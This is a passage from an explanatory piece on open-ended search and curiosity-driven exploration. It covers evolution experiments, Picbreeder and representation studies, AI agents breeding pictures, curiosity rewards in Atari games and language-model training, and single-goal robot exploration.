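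However, direct selection can produce the same ability far more quickly, in weeks. Van Hofwegen and colleagues (2016) grew *E. coli* with citrate as almost the only food and obtained 46 independent citrate-using mutants. The first mutations took as few as 12 generations. This is not a fair comparison, because Lenski's weak citrate users had to compete every day with cells that were very good at using glucose, and because Van Hofwegen and colleagues already knew that the ability was possible and worth selecting for.

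### Whether evolution favours complexity

The argument from evolution is stronger if evolution tends to produce complex organisms. Gould argued in *Full House* (1996) that it need not. Life began close to the simplest form that can survive, so there was little room to become simpler. Even if increases and decreases in complexity are equally likely, the maximum complexity among living organisms will tend to rise as life spreads out from that minimum, while most organisms can stay simple, as bacteria have.

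The palaeobiologist Daniel McShea proposed ways to distinguish this passive spread from a driven trend. In a driven trend, the simplest members of a group should become more complex too, and most descendants should be more complex than their ancestors. McShea applied such tests to mammal backbones and found no general tendency towards complexity. The geneticist Michael Lynch gives drift an even larger role. In small populations, selection is too weak to remove slightly harmful additions to the genome, so these accumulate, and some later become useful.

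Others think selection plays a much larger role. Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003) studied this with self-copying computer programs that earned extra running time by performing logical operations, which let them copy themselves faster. When simpler operations also earned rewards, 23 of 50 populations evolved the most complex one, but none of 50 did when it was the only operation rewarded. This is good evidence that complex abilities need rewarded steps along the way. But Lenski and colleagues had chosen which simpler operations to reward, much as Woolley and Stanley chose where to place waypoints in their maze.

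The two sides of this dispute suggest different lessons for AI. If complexity mostly spreads passively, intelligence may be a rare extreme in an enormous range of outcomes, and a designer who copied evolution could wait a very long time for it. If selection drives complexity, evolution's results are due largely to local pressure. Neither view implies that an agent would become intelligent by exploring without any pressure.

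### Novelty search and evolvability

Undirected search might help build evolvability, the capacity to produce useful new variants, even when the search produces nothing useful at the time. When there is always more space to explore, lineages whose offspring vary widely reach empty niches first, so they spread without any reward for being evolvable. *Novelty Search makes Evolvability Inevitable* (Doncieux, Paolo and colleagues, 2020) tested whether this still happens when the space has limits.

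They used three simulations: a simple mathematical function, a robot in the hard maze that Lehman and Stanley had used, and a two-jointed arm pushing a ball around a square. In each, they compared novelty search with goal-driven search, random selection, and a method that rewarded individuals for getting outside the region already explored. To measure an individual's evolvability, they produced 1,000 to 5,000 mutated offspring from it, divided the possible outcomes into a grid, and recorded how many cells the offspring reached and how evenly they spread over those cells.

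Individuals from novelty search scored higher on both measures, and the scores stayed high long after the population had reached the edges of the space. Doncieux and colleagues explain that novelty scores fall in crowded regions, which keeps sending the search back to neglected ones, so the individuals that survive are those that landed far from their parents. In another test, Doncieux and colleagues replaced the population with random individuals. Evolvability recovered quickly when they kept updating the set of behaviours used to judge novelty, but stayed low when they stopped.

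These results show that a search can become better at producing variety without a reward for doing so. However, Doncieux and colleagues measured variety by the same outcomes they used to reward novelty, such as where a robot or ball ended up. They assumed, but did not test, that offspring with more varied outcomes would adapt better to a new task. They acknowledge that earlier studies of two-legged walking and of mazes with narrow corridors found novelty search less evolvable than goal-driven search. They suggest this is because solutions in those tasks are fragile. If nearly every mutant falls over or hits a wall, few can end up far from where their parents did.

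### How far the analogy with evolution goes

Evolution is a strict filter, since every ancestor of every living thing, going back more than three billion years, survived long enough to reproduce. A simulated agent that wanders without consequences faces no such test. The robots that drove out of Lehman and Stanley's open maze kept earning novelty scores, but an animal that wandered so uselessly would probably leave few descendants.

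Evolution also took an enormous amount of trial and error. More than 99% of the species that have ever lived are extinct, and even a modest step, the use of citrate by bacteria in Lenski's flasks, took 31,500 generations and occurred in only one of twelve populations. Evolution's success at that scale doesn't show that it is efficient. An AI laboratory choosing between undirected exploration and practice on a fixed computing budget needs to know how efficient each one is.

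The evolution of intelligence on Earth also tells us very little about how likely it was, because Earth is a single case and people can only ask the question on a planet where intelligence evolved. Life may have begun on many planets and stayed microbial on nearly all of them, and the evidence from Earth would look the same.

### How people bred pictures

Picbreeder ran from 2008 until about 2016. A user started from random blobs or a picture somebody else had published. The site showed 15 variants, and the user picked one or more as parents for the next 15. A user who liked a result could publish it. The surviving records cover the ancestry of 9,758 published pictures.

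A small neural network called a compositional pattern-producing network draws each picture. Its inputs are a pixel's horizontal position x, vertical position y and distance from the centre, and its outputs are the pixel's hue, saturation and brightness (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025, *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*). Running the network once for every pixel produces the whole picture.

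The neurons use various mathematical functions, including sine waves and bell curves, which make regular patterns easy to produce. Suppose x runs from −1 at the left edge to 1 at the right, and one neuron computes the bell curve exp(−x²). The result is about 0.78 at both x = 0.5 and x = −0.5, and the left half of the neuron's pattern mirrors the right. Any later neuron that uses only this pattern will also produce a symmetric one. Picbreeder evolved its networks with NEAT, the method also used for Lehman and Stanley's maze robots. NEAT enlarges networks gradually, so later pictures can build on such patterns.

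Picbreeder's best-known picture is a car bred by Kenneth Stanley, who led the project. In UCF's *Dr. Ken Stanley and the Myth of the Objective (Part II)* (2015), Stanley recalls starting from an alien face that another user had published, intending to breed more of them. Random mutations produced something that looked like a car, and he pursued that instead. He says nearly all of the site's interesting pictures came from people who were not trying to make them.

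Stanley's group also tried the opposite approach, taking finished pictures as targets and running a program that picked whichever variants looked most like the target, but it did badly. Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2026) report in *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* that evolution towards a single target fails in this setting, even though people have already shown that the pictures can be reached. But they add that quality-diversity methods help, and that gradient descent, which adjusts a network's weights in small steps to reduce its error, works well on a network of suitable structure. A search aimed at a Picbreeder picture can therefore succeed if the method is good.

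Picbreeder had no final goal, but its users were not aimless. Stanley had a goal at each moment and changed it when something better appeared. He also needed to know what cars look like to recognise the car. Users filtered out the vast majority of pictures, which were meaningless blobs. The records don't show how many users set out to make something specific and succeeded, so Stanley's claim about the best pictures can't support a comparison of success rates.

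### Two networks that draw the same skull

Kumar and colleagues argue that the way a network learns a picture affects what it can do afterwards. They used gradient descent to train a second network to reproduce Picbreeder's picture of a skull, and the two pictures looked the same. The second network started with random weights but had the same layers as a version of the Picbreeder network rearranged for this kind of training.

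The networks that produced the two skull images differed internally. Each neuron responds to every pixel, so its activity can also be drawn as a picture. In the Picbreeder network, left-right symmetry appeared in the early layers and persisted, and separate neurons corresponded to the skull's outline, eyes, nose and mouth. In the trained network, the internal pictures were irregular patchworks, and the symmetry appeared only in the final output, after twelve layers that showed no sign of it.

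Kumar and colleagues call the second arrangement a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because the network handles one idea, such as symmetry, with several unconnected mechanisms. It is entangled because things that ought to be independent affect one another. They compare it to tangled code full of copied fragments, and compare its opposite, a unified factored representation, to clean code that defines each function once.

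Kumar and colleagues then tested what other pictures each network could easily produce. They varied one weight at a time and redrew the picture at each value. In the Picbreeder network, one weight opened and closed the skull's mouth, and another made it wink. In the trained network, every weight they tried produced meaningless distortions. They chose which examples to print, but they also published the full set of sweeps. The difference between the networks also held when they varied random combinations of weights.

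The Picbreeder skull's history suggests an explanation. Symmetry appeared between steps 20 and 36 of its ancestry, and a face with eyes and a mouth appeared before anything like a skull, so later pictures inherited those features. Gradient descent optimized directly for the finished pixels, and its objective did not reward using the same computation for both halves of the image.

This is the best evidence that undirected search can improve internal representation as well as widen variety. But the two networks differed in several ways at once:

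| | Picbreeder skull | Trained skull |
|---|---|---|
| How the network changed | Random mutation and breeding | Gradient descent |
| Connections | Few, added gradually | Many, present from the start |
| What guided the changes | People's choices | Error against the finished picture |
| Earlier pictures | A long series, including symmetric patterns and faces | None |

People also tend to like symmetry, so they may have selected for orderly networks without knowing it. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge most of these complications, but they have one piece of evidence against giving NEAT all the credit. In 2011, Woolley and Stanley used NEAT to evolve networks with Picbreeder pictures as targets, and these networks had more neurons and connections than the originals. But that experiment both removed the people and added a target, so it cannot show which change mattered.

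### Tests of the hypothesis

Two papers from 2026 point to causes other than open-ended search. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested the role of the connections by keeping the sparse wiring of a Picbreeder network, giving its weights new random values and training it by gradient descent. The retrained network was partly orderly, with many symmetric internal pictures, but it never became as clean as the original.

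They then looked for good wiring without copying it from Picbreeder. Starting with a dense trained network, they repeatedly found pairs of neurons that responded almost identically, removed one of each pair and retrained the rest. In one case this cut the network from 5,477 weights to 343 and left much clearer internal pictures. To score the results, they changed each remaining weight slightly and asked an AI model whether the picture still showed the same object. Three standard methods of shrinking a network to the same final size scored zero on the skull, a butterfly and an apple, while the new method scored above zero on all three. The best number of layers differed from picture to picture.

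Wiring therefore explains part of the difference, and gradient descent can find some of the order by itself, so the skull comparison overstates the effect of having no target. Picbreeder's history still matters because it produced the wiring in the first experiment.

Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, went further and changed the objective itself. The group includes Lehman and Stanley, who had helped to propose the original hypothesis. They trained a second, smaller network to compress the main network's internal activity and reconstruct it. The main network then had to reduce

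total error = task error + λ × reconstruction error

where λ sets how much the second term counts. Irregular activity is hard to compress, so the main network had an incentive to become more regular. With this addition, some networks trained on the Picbreeder butterfly developed much more symmetric internal pictures. The results varied with the random starting weights, and the successful networks drew the butterfly's small body slightly less well.

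Sheppard and colleagues also tested whether this regularity was useful. They trained a small network, built like a language model, on half of the 9,312 possible division problems in arithmetic modulo 97, where numbers wrap around as on a clock. Networks trained on such problems often memorise the training examples long before they can solve new ones. The typical run with a standard method for discouraging large weights took 98,000 training steps to reach 99% accuracy on the unseen half. The most effective version of the new method cut this to 8,000, although each step took more computation.

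Kumar and colleagues had suggested that good representations might depend on the indirect path of an open-ended search. Sheppard and colleagues conclude that a well-chosen addition to ordinary training may be enough to produce them. If so, adding a second objective can sometimes remedy a poor one. Open-ended search still contributed to the discovery, because researchers learned from Picbreeder's networks what kind of regularity to look for.

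It is unclear how much this applies to large language models. Kumar and colleagues point out that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, could add up pencils, pens and erasers but gave the wrong total for chickens, ducks and geese in all three trials. This suggests that it handled the same sum in different ways, but a wrong answer is only indirect evidence of what happens inside a model. Although GPT-4 got such sums right, Kumar and colleagues reply that a model can answer correctly and still be fractured, as the network trained to draw the skull was. That is possible, but then better answers cannot count against the hypothesis, so researchers need to test it by looking inside the models.

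The evidence on how language models represent knowledge internally is mixed. Sheppard and colleagues cite research that found orderly structures in language models for counting, colours and days of the week. They also cite a test in which GPT-5 followed instructions 18.3% less well after changes to the prompt that did not affect its meaning. They suggest that models may represent well-covered topics cleanly and rare ones badly.

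There is also a theoretical reason to expect some order without open-ended search. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) explains that a network can save a lot of space by tracking independent things separately. For three things with ten possible states each, a joint list of probabilities needs 999 independent numbers, while separate lists need only 27. But this saving depends on the things being independent, and training may not find the compact solution even when one exists.

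### Replacing the people with AI models

Earle and colleagues rebuilt Picbreeder and replaced its users with AI models that can interpret pictures. Ten agents worked in parallel on a shared archive. At the start of each session, an agent saw 100 published pictures and chose one to continue from, or started from scratch. It then picked parents from 15 variants in each of 20 generations and published one result. Separate copies of the model rated the pictures. Each experiment ran for 2,000 sessions and was repeated six times, mostly with Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025.

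The agents in the AI Picbreeder experiment were instructed to evolve images that "resemble familiar real-world objects". No agent had to make a particular object, but all of them had a general goal that the original site had not set. Sakana AI's *The AI Picbreeder Experiment*, a summary from the company where several of the researchers work, is therefore only partly right to describe the system as having no target picture and no explicit definition of progress.

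Earle and colleagues compared the archives with four measures. The first is how well, for each of 1,824 common nouns, the best-matching picture fits the noun. Two others measure how widely the pictures vary in appearance and in meaning, using a model's captions to represent meaning. The last, tree balance, is higher when the pictures' family tree branches more evenly.

| Who chose the pictures | Match to nouns | Visual variety | Variety of meaning | Tree balance |
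|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.089 | 0.681 | 0.730 | 0.363 |
| Nobody (all choices random) | 0.080 | 0.612 | 0.692 | 0.540 |
| AI, default settings | 0.087 | 0.614 | 0.696 | 0.235 |
| AI, 25% of selection steps random | 0.088 | 0.638 | 0.717 | 0.249 |
| AI, no memory of earlier steps | 0.082 | 0.527 | 0.632 | 0.305 |
| AI, memory of the whole session | 0.083 | 0.595 | 0.697 | 0.350 |
| AI, 100 personalities | 0.089 | 0.659 | 0.710 | 0.473 |
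| AI, 1,000 personalities | 0.088 | 0.665 | 0.734 | 0.476 |

With default settings, the agents made recognisable pictures, but these were hardly more varied than those produced by random choice. The agents kept choosing the same parent images and published dozens of nearly identical pictures of foxes and fishbones, much as language models repeat a few typical answers to an open question. One human lineage went from a face to an eye, then to a frog and a car, while an AI lineage reached a car in smaller steps, through a car seat, a dashboard and a bonnet ornament.

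When random choices replaced a quarter of the agents' selection steps, variety rose and the pictures stayed recognisable. More randomness made the pictures less clear. Even when every selection within a session was random, a few recognisable forms emerged, because the agents still chose which published pictures to continue from.

More memory did not steadily improve the results. Agents with no memory published duplicates, and agents that saw one previous step gave the best match to common nouns. With ten steps, several archives filled up with pictures of drink cans seen from above. Agents that remembered the whole session recovered much of the lost variety, but they were also told to explain how their picture was new, so the recovery may not be due to memory.

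Giving the agents personalities had the largest effect on variety. Earle and colleagues had a language model write short personality descriptions, such as a bored teenager trying to break the system or someone searching for the colour of terracotta clay, and gave one to each agent at the start of a session. Ten personalities did not help much, because each agent tended to keep to its own part of the archive. The agent searching for terracotta, for example, produced a large set of nearly identical reddish squares. With 1,000 personalities, agents usually had to start from pictures that suited a different personality, and variety of meaning slightly exceeded the human score.

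That score overstates how well the agents did, however. Between 10% and 20% of the pictures in their archives were dense, uninterpretable patterns, which the captioning model seems to have described in many different ways. The measures are also a weak guide to quality in general. Random choice scored 0.692 for variety of meaning, only slightly below the 0.730 for people, even though it produced noise and the human archive was full of faces, animals and vehicles. Earle and colleagues judge the human archive more evocative and diverse.

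People also seemed better at knowing when to continue. When agents could choose when to stop, they published quickly and ended their sessions, so Earle and colleagues fixed the length at 20 generations. Half of the human sessions lasted no more than 11 generations, but the longest lasted 765. Gemini 3 Pro, though more advanced, did worse than Gemini 2.5 Pro and often kept returning to mushrooms.

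One of the AI archives contained a skull, so Earle and colleagues repeated the test of varying single weights. The picture changed fairly smoothly and usually still looked like a skull, unlike the skull from the network trained by gradient descent, but no weight cleanly controlled the mouth or an eye. This suggests that orderly networks don't require human taste. The result doesn't settle the role of open-ended search, because the AI skull also evolved through NEAT, was much cruder than the original, and is only one example.

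## Curiosity as a built-in reward

Picbreeder relied on people, and later on AI models, to recognise what was interesting. An agent exploring alone can instead follow an intrinsic reward, which researchers often call curiosity. Curiosity rewards have greatly improved performance in a few games and mazes where points are very rare. Across 60 Atari games, though, they helped in some and hurt performance in about as many others.

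The agent usually learns from a weighted sum,

r = e + β × i

where e is the reward from the task, i is the intrinsic reward and β sets how much curiosity counts. There are several formulas for i, and they produce quite different behaviour.

### Prediction error

In 1991 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed rewarding an agent for its own prediction errors. The further off its forward model is about the result of an action, the more the agent earns. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, used this version:

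i = ‖f(xₜ, aₜ) − φ(xₜ₊₁)‖²

At step t, the agent observes xₜ and takes action aₜ. The encoder φ turns each observation into a short list of numbers, and the forward model f predicts the next list. The reward is the sum of the squared differences between the predicted and actual lists. If the model predicts (2, 3) and the actual list is (2, 5), the reward is 4.

This reward sends the agent to places it has rarely visited, or where objects behave in complicated ways, and it shrinks as the model improves. The choice of encoder matters a lot. Predicting raw pixels worked badly in every environment where Burda and colleagues compared encoders, probably because small irrelevant details dominated the error. One better encoder is a network trained to work out which action led from one image to the next. It tends to keep information about what the agent can affect, such as its own position, and drop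 the rest, like drifting clouds.

### The noisy television

Some things stay unpredictable however long an agent watches them. The standard example is a television showing random static. An agent rewarded for its prediction errors would watch it forever.

A fair coin illustrates the problem. If heads counts as 1 and tails as 0, the best prediction is 0.5, and the squared error is 0.25 whichever way the coin lands. For a switch that always turns on a light, which counts as 1, the agent also starts by predicting 0.5, but its prediction moves halfway to 1 after each press.

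| Try | Switch: squared error | Switch: fall in error | Coin: squared error | Coin: fall in error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | – | 0.25 | – |
| 2 | 0.0625 | 0.1875 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.0156 | 0.0469 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.0039 | 0.0117 | 0.25 | 0 |

Over 100 tries of each, an agent rewarded for its prediction errors earns 25 points from the coin and about 0.33 from the switch, so it will keep tossing the coin.

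Learning progress, which Schmidhuber also proposed in 1991, rewards the fall in error instead:

i = earlier error − recent error

The agent now earns no reward from the coin. It earns just under 0.25 in total from the switch, and when that reward runs out it moves on to something it can still learn. It also avoids anything that is still too hard, because its errors there don't fall. In a 2007 version by Pierre-Yves Oudeyer, Frédéric Kaplan and Verena Hafner, the agent groups similar situations and favours the group where its errors are falling fastest.

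Learning progress is the more sensible reward in principle, but harder to use. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) points out that measuring how much a model improves takes a lot of computation, which makes the approach hard to scale. Most real errors also fluctuate between tries, unlike the coin's constant 0.25, so the agent has to average over many tries to distinguish progress from luck.

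In the large-scale study, Burda and colleagues trained an agent to cross a maze of nine rooms, with a task reward only at the far end. Without curiosity, the agent never found the goal. With a prediction-error reward, it typically learned to reach the goal every time. When they added a television to the maze and gave the agent an action that changed the channel at random, learning slowed drastically, although some agents eventually reached the goal consistently. An encoder that keeps only what the agent can affect does not help here, because the agent can change the channel with what *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) calls a "remote control".

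### Novelty

Novelty search compares whole candidates with earlier ones, but a single agent can also earn a novelty reward at every step. The simplest version counts visits:

i = 1/√n

where n is the number of times the agent has been in its present situation. The first visit earns 1, the fourth earns 0.5 and the hundredth earns 0.1.

Counting works in a small grid, but in a video game almost every image is slightly different from all the others. A pseudo-count gets round this with a model that estimates how likely each image is. If ρ is the estimate before the model trains on an image and ρ′ is the estimate after it does, then

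n ≈ ρ(1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ)

An image whose estimated probability rises from 1/100 to 2/101 gets a pseudo-count of 1. A familiar image's estimated probability barely changes, so its pseudo-count is high and its reward is low.

Random network distillation, or RND, avoids estimating probabilities. It starts with a neural network g that has random weights and never changes. A second network, ĝ, trains on the agent's observations to copy the first one's output, and the reward is the remaining error:

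i = ‖ĝ(x) − g(x)‖²

The error is small for images like those the agent has already seen. A coin toss soon stops producing much reward because heads and tails both become familiar, even though the agent can't predict which will come next. Static is harder because every frame is new. *Beyond Surprise* (2023) found that an agent using RND still got its highest curiosity rewards from a noisy television. Adding a memory, so that the agent got larger rewards for unusual kinds of surprise, reduced the distraction. The agent with this memory was the only curious one in the test to outperform an agent without curiosity, and its lead was small.

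### Empowerment

Empowerment, which Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced in 2005, measures how much an agent's actions can affect what it later senses. In symbols,

i = max I(A; S′)

where A is the action, S′ is what the agent senses afterwards and I is the mutual information between them. The maximum is over all the ways the agent could choose its actions.

If every action has one certain result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different results. A robot that can move in four directions has four possible results on open floor, which gives 2 bits. In a corner, walls block two of its moves and leave it in place, so there are three possible results, which gives 1.58 bits. If someone shuts the robot in a crate, it has 0 bits. A coin also gives 0 bits if the robot can toss it with either hand but can't affect how it lands.

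An agent rewarded for empowerment moves toward positions where it has many options and avoids traps. However, it has no reason to leave a good position, and it must know roughly what its actions do before it can calculate the reward. Empowerment is therefore better for keeping options open than for finding new things.

### Learning from curiosity alone

Burda and colleagues ran the first large study of agents whose only reward was curiosity. They used 54 simulated environments, 48 of them Atari games, and hid both the score and the signal that a game had ended. They hid the end signal because it can reveal the task. In Breakout, for example, an agent can score well just by staying alive.

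The best-performing agents still collected more points than random play in 75% of the Atari games. In Breakout, each brick knocked out leaves a more complicated pattern that is harder to predict, so the agent scored points as a by-product of seeking unpredictability. It also avoided losing, because a new game starts with a familiar wall of bricks. Another agent got through 11 levels of Super Mario Bros. with 2,048 copies of the game running in parallel.

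Random play is a weak baseline, and curious agents did worse than it in some games. Burda and colleagues also suggest that the games themselves helped. Designers place rewards to lead players towards new things, so seeking novelty often scores points too. Seeking novelty may help less in places that weren't designed this way, such as an unfamiliar warehouse.

There is some evidence that curiosity also improves how an agent represents what it sees. In *Learning to Play With Intrinsically-Motivated, Self-Aware Agents* (2018), Haber, Mrowca and colleagues put an agent in a simulated room with up to two simple objects, such as cones and cylinders. One network predicted the effects of the agent's actions, and a second predicted how wrong the first would be. The agent favoured actions with high predicted errors. It first learned how its own movement changed the view, then paid more attention to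 the objects, and eventually gathered them together. Afterwards, its visual network detected and recognised objects better than those of several comparison agents. This order of learning depended on the room containing nothing inherently unpredictable. Haber and colleagues warn that an agent rewarded for errors will otherwise fixate on what it can't learn.

### Montezuma's Revenge

The Atari game Montezuma's Revenge became the main test of curiosity because its rewards can be hundreds of steps apart. On the first level, the player explores a temple of 24 rooms, collecting keys and avoiding skulls and lasers. Burda and colleagues trained an agent on both the score and a curiosity reward called RND, and it averaged 8,152 points. The same agent without a curiosity reward averaged 2,497, and human players averaged 4,753. Agents trained on curiosity alone consistently found more than half of the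 rooms, and one found 21.

An agent rewarded for errors in predicting the next image scored only 400 points. The researchers had made the game repeat the previous action at random to stop agents from memorising a fixed sequence of moves. As a result, an agent at the edge of a room couldn't predict whether its next step would take it into the next room. The agent kept going back and forth between two rooms because the crossings, like the images on a noisy television, stayed unpredictable and so kept earning it rewards.

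To finish the level, a player must save two of the four keys for the last two doors, although using them on easier doors brings an immediate reward. The RND agent rarely saved them, because curiosity about the next few steps gave it too little reason to. Once it had collected all the points it could reliably get, it often jumped back and forth over a moving skull. Burda and colleagues suggest that such dangerous moments stayed rare in its experience and so kept earning a curiosity reward.

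### The wider set of Atari games

In *On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment*, Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2021) asked how much of this progress came from curiosity and how much from better learning algorithms. They tested several curiosity rewards on the same strong agent, Rainbow, training it on 60 Atari games for 200 million frames each. They compared the results with Rainbow exploring only through occasional random actions.

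Six of the hardest games appear in both studies:

| Game | Burda: no curiosity | Burda: RND | Taïga: no curiosity | Taïga: RND |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 2,497 | 8,152 | 780 | 5,199 |
| Venture | 0 | 1,859 | 1,592 | 1,555 |
| Private Eye | 105 | 8,666 | 26,039 | 19,422 |
| Gravitar | 3,426 | 3,906 | 1,999 | 1,246 |
| Solaris | 3,387 | 3,282 | 1,793 | 1,684 |
| Pitfall! | 0 | −3 | −5 | −2 |

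RND greatly improved the score in Montezuma's Revenge in both studies, but in Venture and Private Eye it helped only the agent that made almost no progress without it. Rainbow did well in both of those games without RND. Taïga and colleagues suggest this is because Rainbow replays important moments from its memory more often than others, so it can learn from a single lucky find and doesn't need a reward for returning to it.

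The gains and losses across all 60 games roughly cancelled out. RND raised the score in Yars' Revenge from 44,143 to 56,794 but cut the score in Chopper Command from 12,578 to 2,675. The only method that consistently improved scores was adding adjustable noise to the agent's network, which involves no curiosity reward. Taïga and colleagues had first tuned the rewards on Montezuma's Revenge, but tuning them on five other games led to the same conclusion. Training for five times as long didn't help in the hard games, except for RND in Montezuma's Revenge.

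These results are strong evidence against adding a curiosity reward by default. They are a less complete test of RND. In an earlier version of the study, *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment*, Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2019) acknowledge leaving out other techniques that had been critical to RND's original score.

Later curiosity rewards have done better on the hard games. *Unlocking the Power of Representations in Long-term Novelty-based Exploration* (2023) reports better-than-human scores in all eight hard games it tested, using a novelty reward in a more advanced agent. Those tests did not repeat the agent's actions at random, which removes one source of noise. No single method is clearly best. In *Value Bonuses using Ensemble Errors for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a new method beat an older one in all six Atari games tested,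 but a third method overtook it in Gravitar late in training.

### Curiosity in language models

Training a language model to reason is like training an agent to play Montezuma's Revenge in that rewards are sparse. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) explains that the model usually gets a reward only for its final answer, so it must find a whole chain of good steps before it can learn much.

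Dai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *CDE*, first tried counting visits. They converted each chain of reasoning into a list of numbers and sorted the lists into cells, but most fell into the same few cells, so the counts said little about which reasoning was new. They then used the model's own surprise at its answer:

B = −(1/T) Σ log π(oₜ)

where T is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the answer and π(oₜ) is the probability the model gave to each token when it wrote it. If every token had a probability of 0.9, B is about 0.11. If every token had a probability of 0.5, B is about 0.69.

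Random gibberish would score highest of all, so this reward has a noisy television built in. Dai and colleagues therefore cap it at a fraction of the task reward:

total reward = r + ω × min(|r|/κ, αB)

Here r is the task reward, κ sets the cap, α scales the surprise, and ω shrinks during training. Suppose a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one −1, with κ = 4 and both ω and α equal to 1:

| Answer | Familiar (B = 0.11) | Unusual (B = 0.69) |
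|---|---|---|
| Right | 1.11 | 1.25 |
| Wrong | −0.89 | −0.75 |

Every right answer still scores higher than every wrong one. Curiosity only favours unusual right answers over familiar ones, and penalises confident mistakes more than hesitant ones. Dai and colleagues also tried a second signal, the disagreement among several estimates of how well an answer would do. Their methods gained about 3 percentage points on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. That is a useful improvement, but it comes from tightly limited exploration within an assigned task.

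*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) rewards unlikely steps in reasoning, with a penalty that stops a few very improbable tokens from dominating. In *Curiosity Driven Knowledge Retrieval for Mobile Agents* (2026), an agent operating a phone looks up information when it is uncertain about an unfamiliar app, but curiosity is not used as a reward.

### The cost of exploring before knowing the task

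Curiosity would be most valuable to an agent that doesn't yet know its task, like the robot arm waiting for its first order. *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* analyzes mathematically what such exploration can achieve and what it requires. It covers environments with S possible states, A possible actions, H steps per episode and a reward of at most 1 per step.

The algorithm works as follows:

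1. Choose a state and a time step, and give the agent an artificial reward for being in that state at that time.
2. Train policies that earn this reward, and repeat for every state and time step.
3. Run policies picked at random from the whole collection, and record what happens.
4. Use the records to estimate where each action leads.
5. When a task arrives, work out a policy from these estimates.

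The agent can safely ignore states that are almost impossible to reach, because they would add very little to its expected reward in any task.

The guarantee is that, with high probability, the agent can then find a policy within ε of the best possible total reward. This holds for any number of tasks at once, even if someone chooses them after seeing the data. For small ε, the number of exploration episodes needed is at most about

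H⁵S²A / ε²

The paper also proves that, in the worst case, any algorithm needs at least about H²S²A/ε² episodes to do this. Learning one known task takes about H²SA/ε² episodes, so not knowing the task multiplies the number needed by at least about S, the number of states.

A small warehouse might have 100 states, 4 actions and 10 steps per episode, with ε set to 1 out of a possible total reward of 10. Ignoring constant and logarithmic factors, learning one known task takes about 40,000 episodes, and preparing for every possible task takes at least 4 million. At that minimum, exploring first saves episodes overall only if the agent will face more than about 100 tasks. The algorithm's guarantee requires many more episodes than the minimum.

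These figures are for the worst case, which includes tasks nobody will give a warehouse arm, such as holding its gripper at one exact height for an hour. A robot's likely tasks have a lot in common, so an agent that explores only for those tasks could need far less data, but it would be relying on somebody's idea of what is useful. The theory also assumes a list of separate states that the agent can visit repeatedly, which a robot with a camera doesn't have.

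### One distant goal and no feedback

*A Single Goal is All You Need* (Liu, Tang and Eysenbach, 2024), a Princeton study, found that a simulated robot arm can explore well without any reward, whether for curiosity or for progress. The researchers gave the arm one example of the result they wanted, such as a lid sitting on a box, and it tried to reach that result in every trial.

The method, contrastive reinforcement learning, trains two encoders on whatever the arm does. One encodes the present situation and action, and the other encodes a possible future situation. Training makes the two codes similar if that future situation followed and dissimilar otherwise. The arm then favours actions whose codes are most similar to the code for the goal.

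The arm took an average of 3,197 trials to first put the lid on the box, 9,329 to move a block between bins and 15,895 to insert a peg into a hole. Random movement succeeded at none of these tasks in 600,000 trials. Long before its first success, the arm learned to move its hand, then to push objects, and then to pick them up. It also did things with no obvious use, such as flipping the lid over. Once it could reach the goal reliably, it explored less.

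In Schwarz's Princeton news article *Without feedback, AI systems learn to explore* (2025), Liu calls this behaviour "almost childlike" and recalls the robot dropping a block and batting it into the box as if playing table tennis. Eysenbach says more cautiously that the two kinds of exploration seem structurally a bit similar.

The article also reports that the robots learned faster than ones given feedback. They did in the tests, but this doesn't show that feedback is harmful, because the agents with a detailed reward used a different learning algorithm. Other algorithms given only the single goal also rarely reached it. In a fairer comparison, which used the same algorithm throughout, training on the single hard goal worked better than training on a range of easy and hard goals chosen by people, both in all three arm tasks and in a maze.

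Liu and colleagues did not know why the method explored so well. In October 2025, Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL*, offered an explanation. The agent behaves as if it earned a hidden reward,

i = ψ(s) · ψ(g)

where ψ(s) is the code for a situation and ψ(g) is the code for the goal. The product is close to 1 when the codes are nearly the same and 0 when they are unrelated. At first all the codes are alike, so every place resembles the goal. As the agent visits places without finding the goal, training has to tell those places apart, and their codes lose what they had in common with the goal's. The hidden reward there falls towards 0, so the agent moves on to places it hasn't ruled out. When it finally reaches the goal, the reward rises along the successful path.

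Bastankhah and colleagues tested this explanation by changing the codes. When they gave one patch of a four-room maze the same code as the goal, the agent made detours to visit it. When they gave a whole room the opposite code, the agent avoided that room. A version that stored the codes in a table, without neural networks, also explored well. But when they replaced the codes with a separate similarity score for each pair of places, the agent needed about 100 times as much experience, so the compact codes seem to be essential.

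This makes it hard to classify the behaviour as directed or undirected. A person chooses the goal, but for thousands of trials the agent gets no feedback on whether it is getting closer, and it spends much of that time on things unrelated to the goal. Even when Bastankhah and colleagues gave one agent a random code that matched no real place as its goal, it worked its way through the four rooms. But when Liu and colleagues set an unreachable goal in another maze, the agent headed towards it, got stuck and left a fair part of the maze unexplored.

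In Lehman and Stanley's hard maze, a dead end kept its good score however often robots failed there. The hidden reward also avoids this problem, because a dead end looks less like the goal to the Princeton agent each time the agent fails to reach the goal from there.

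## What play does for animals and children

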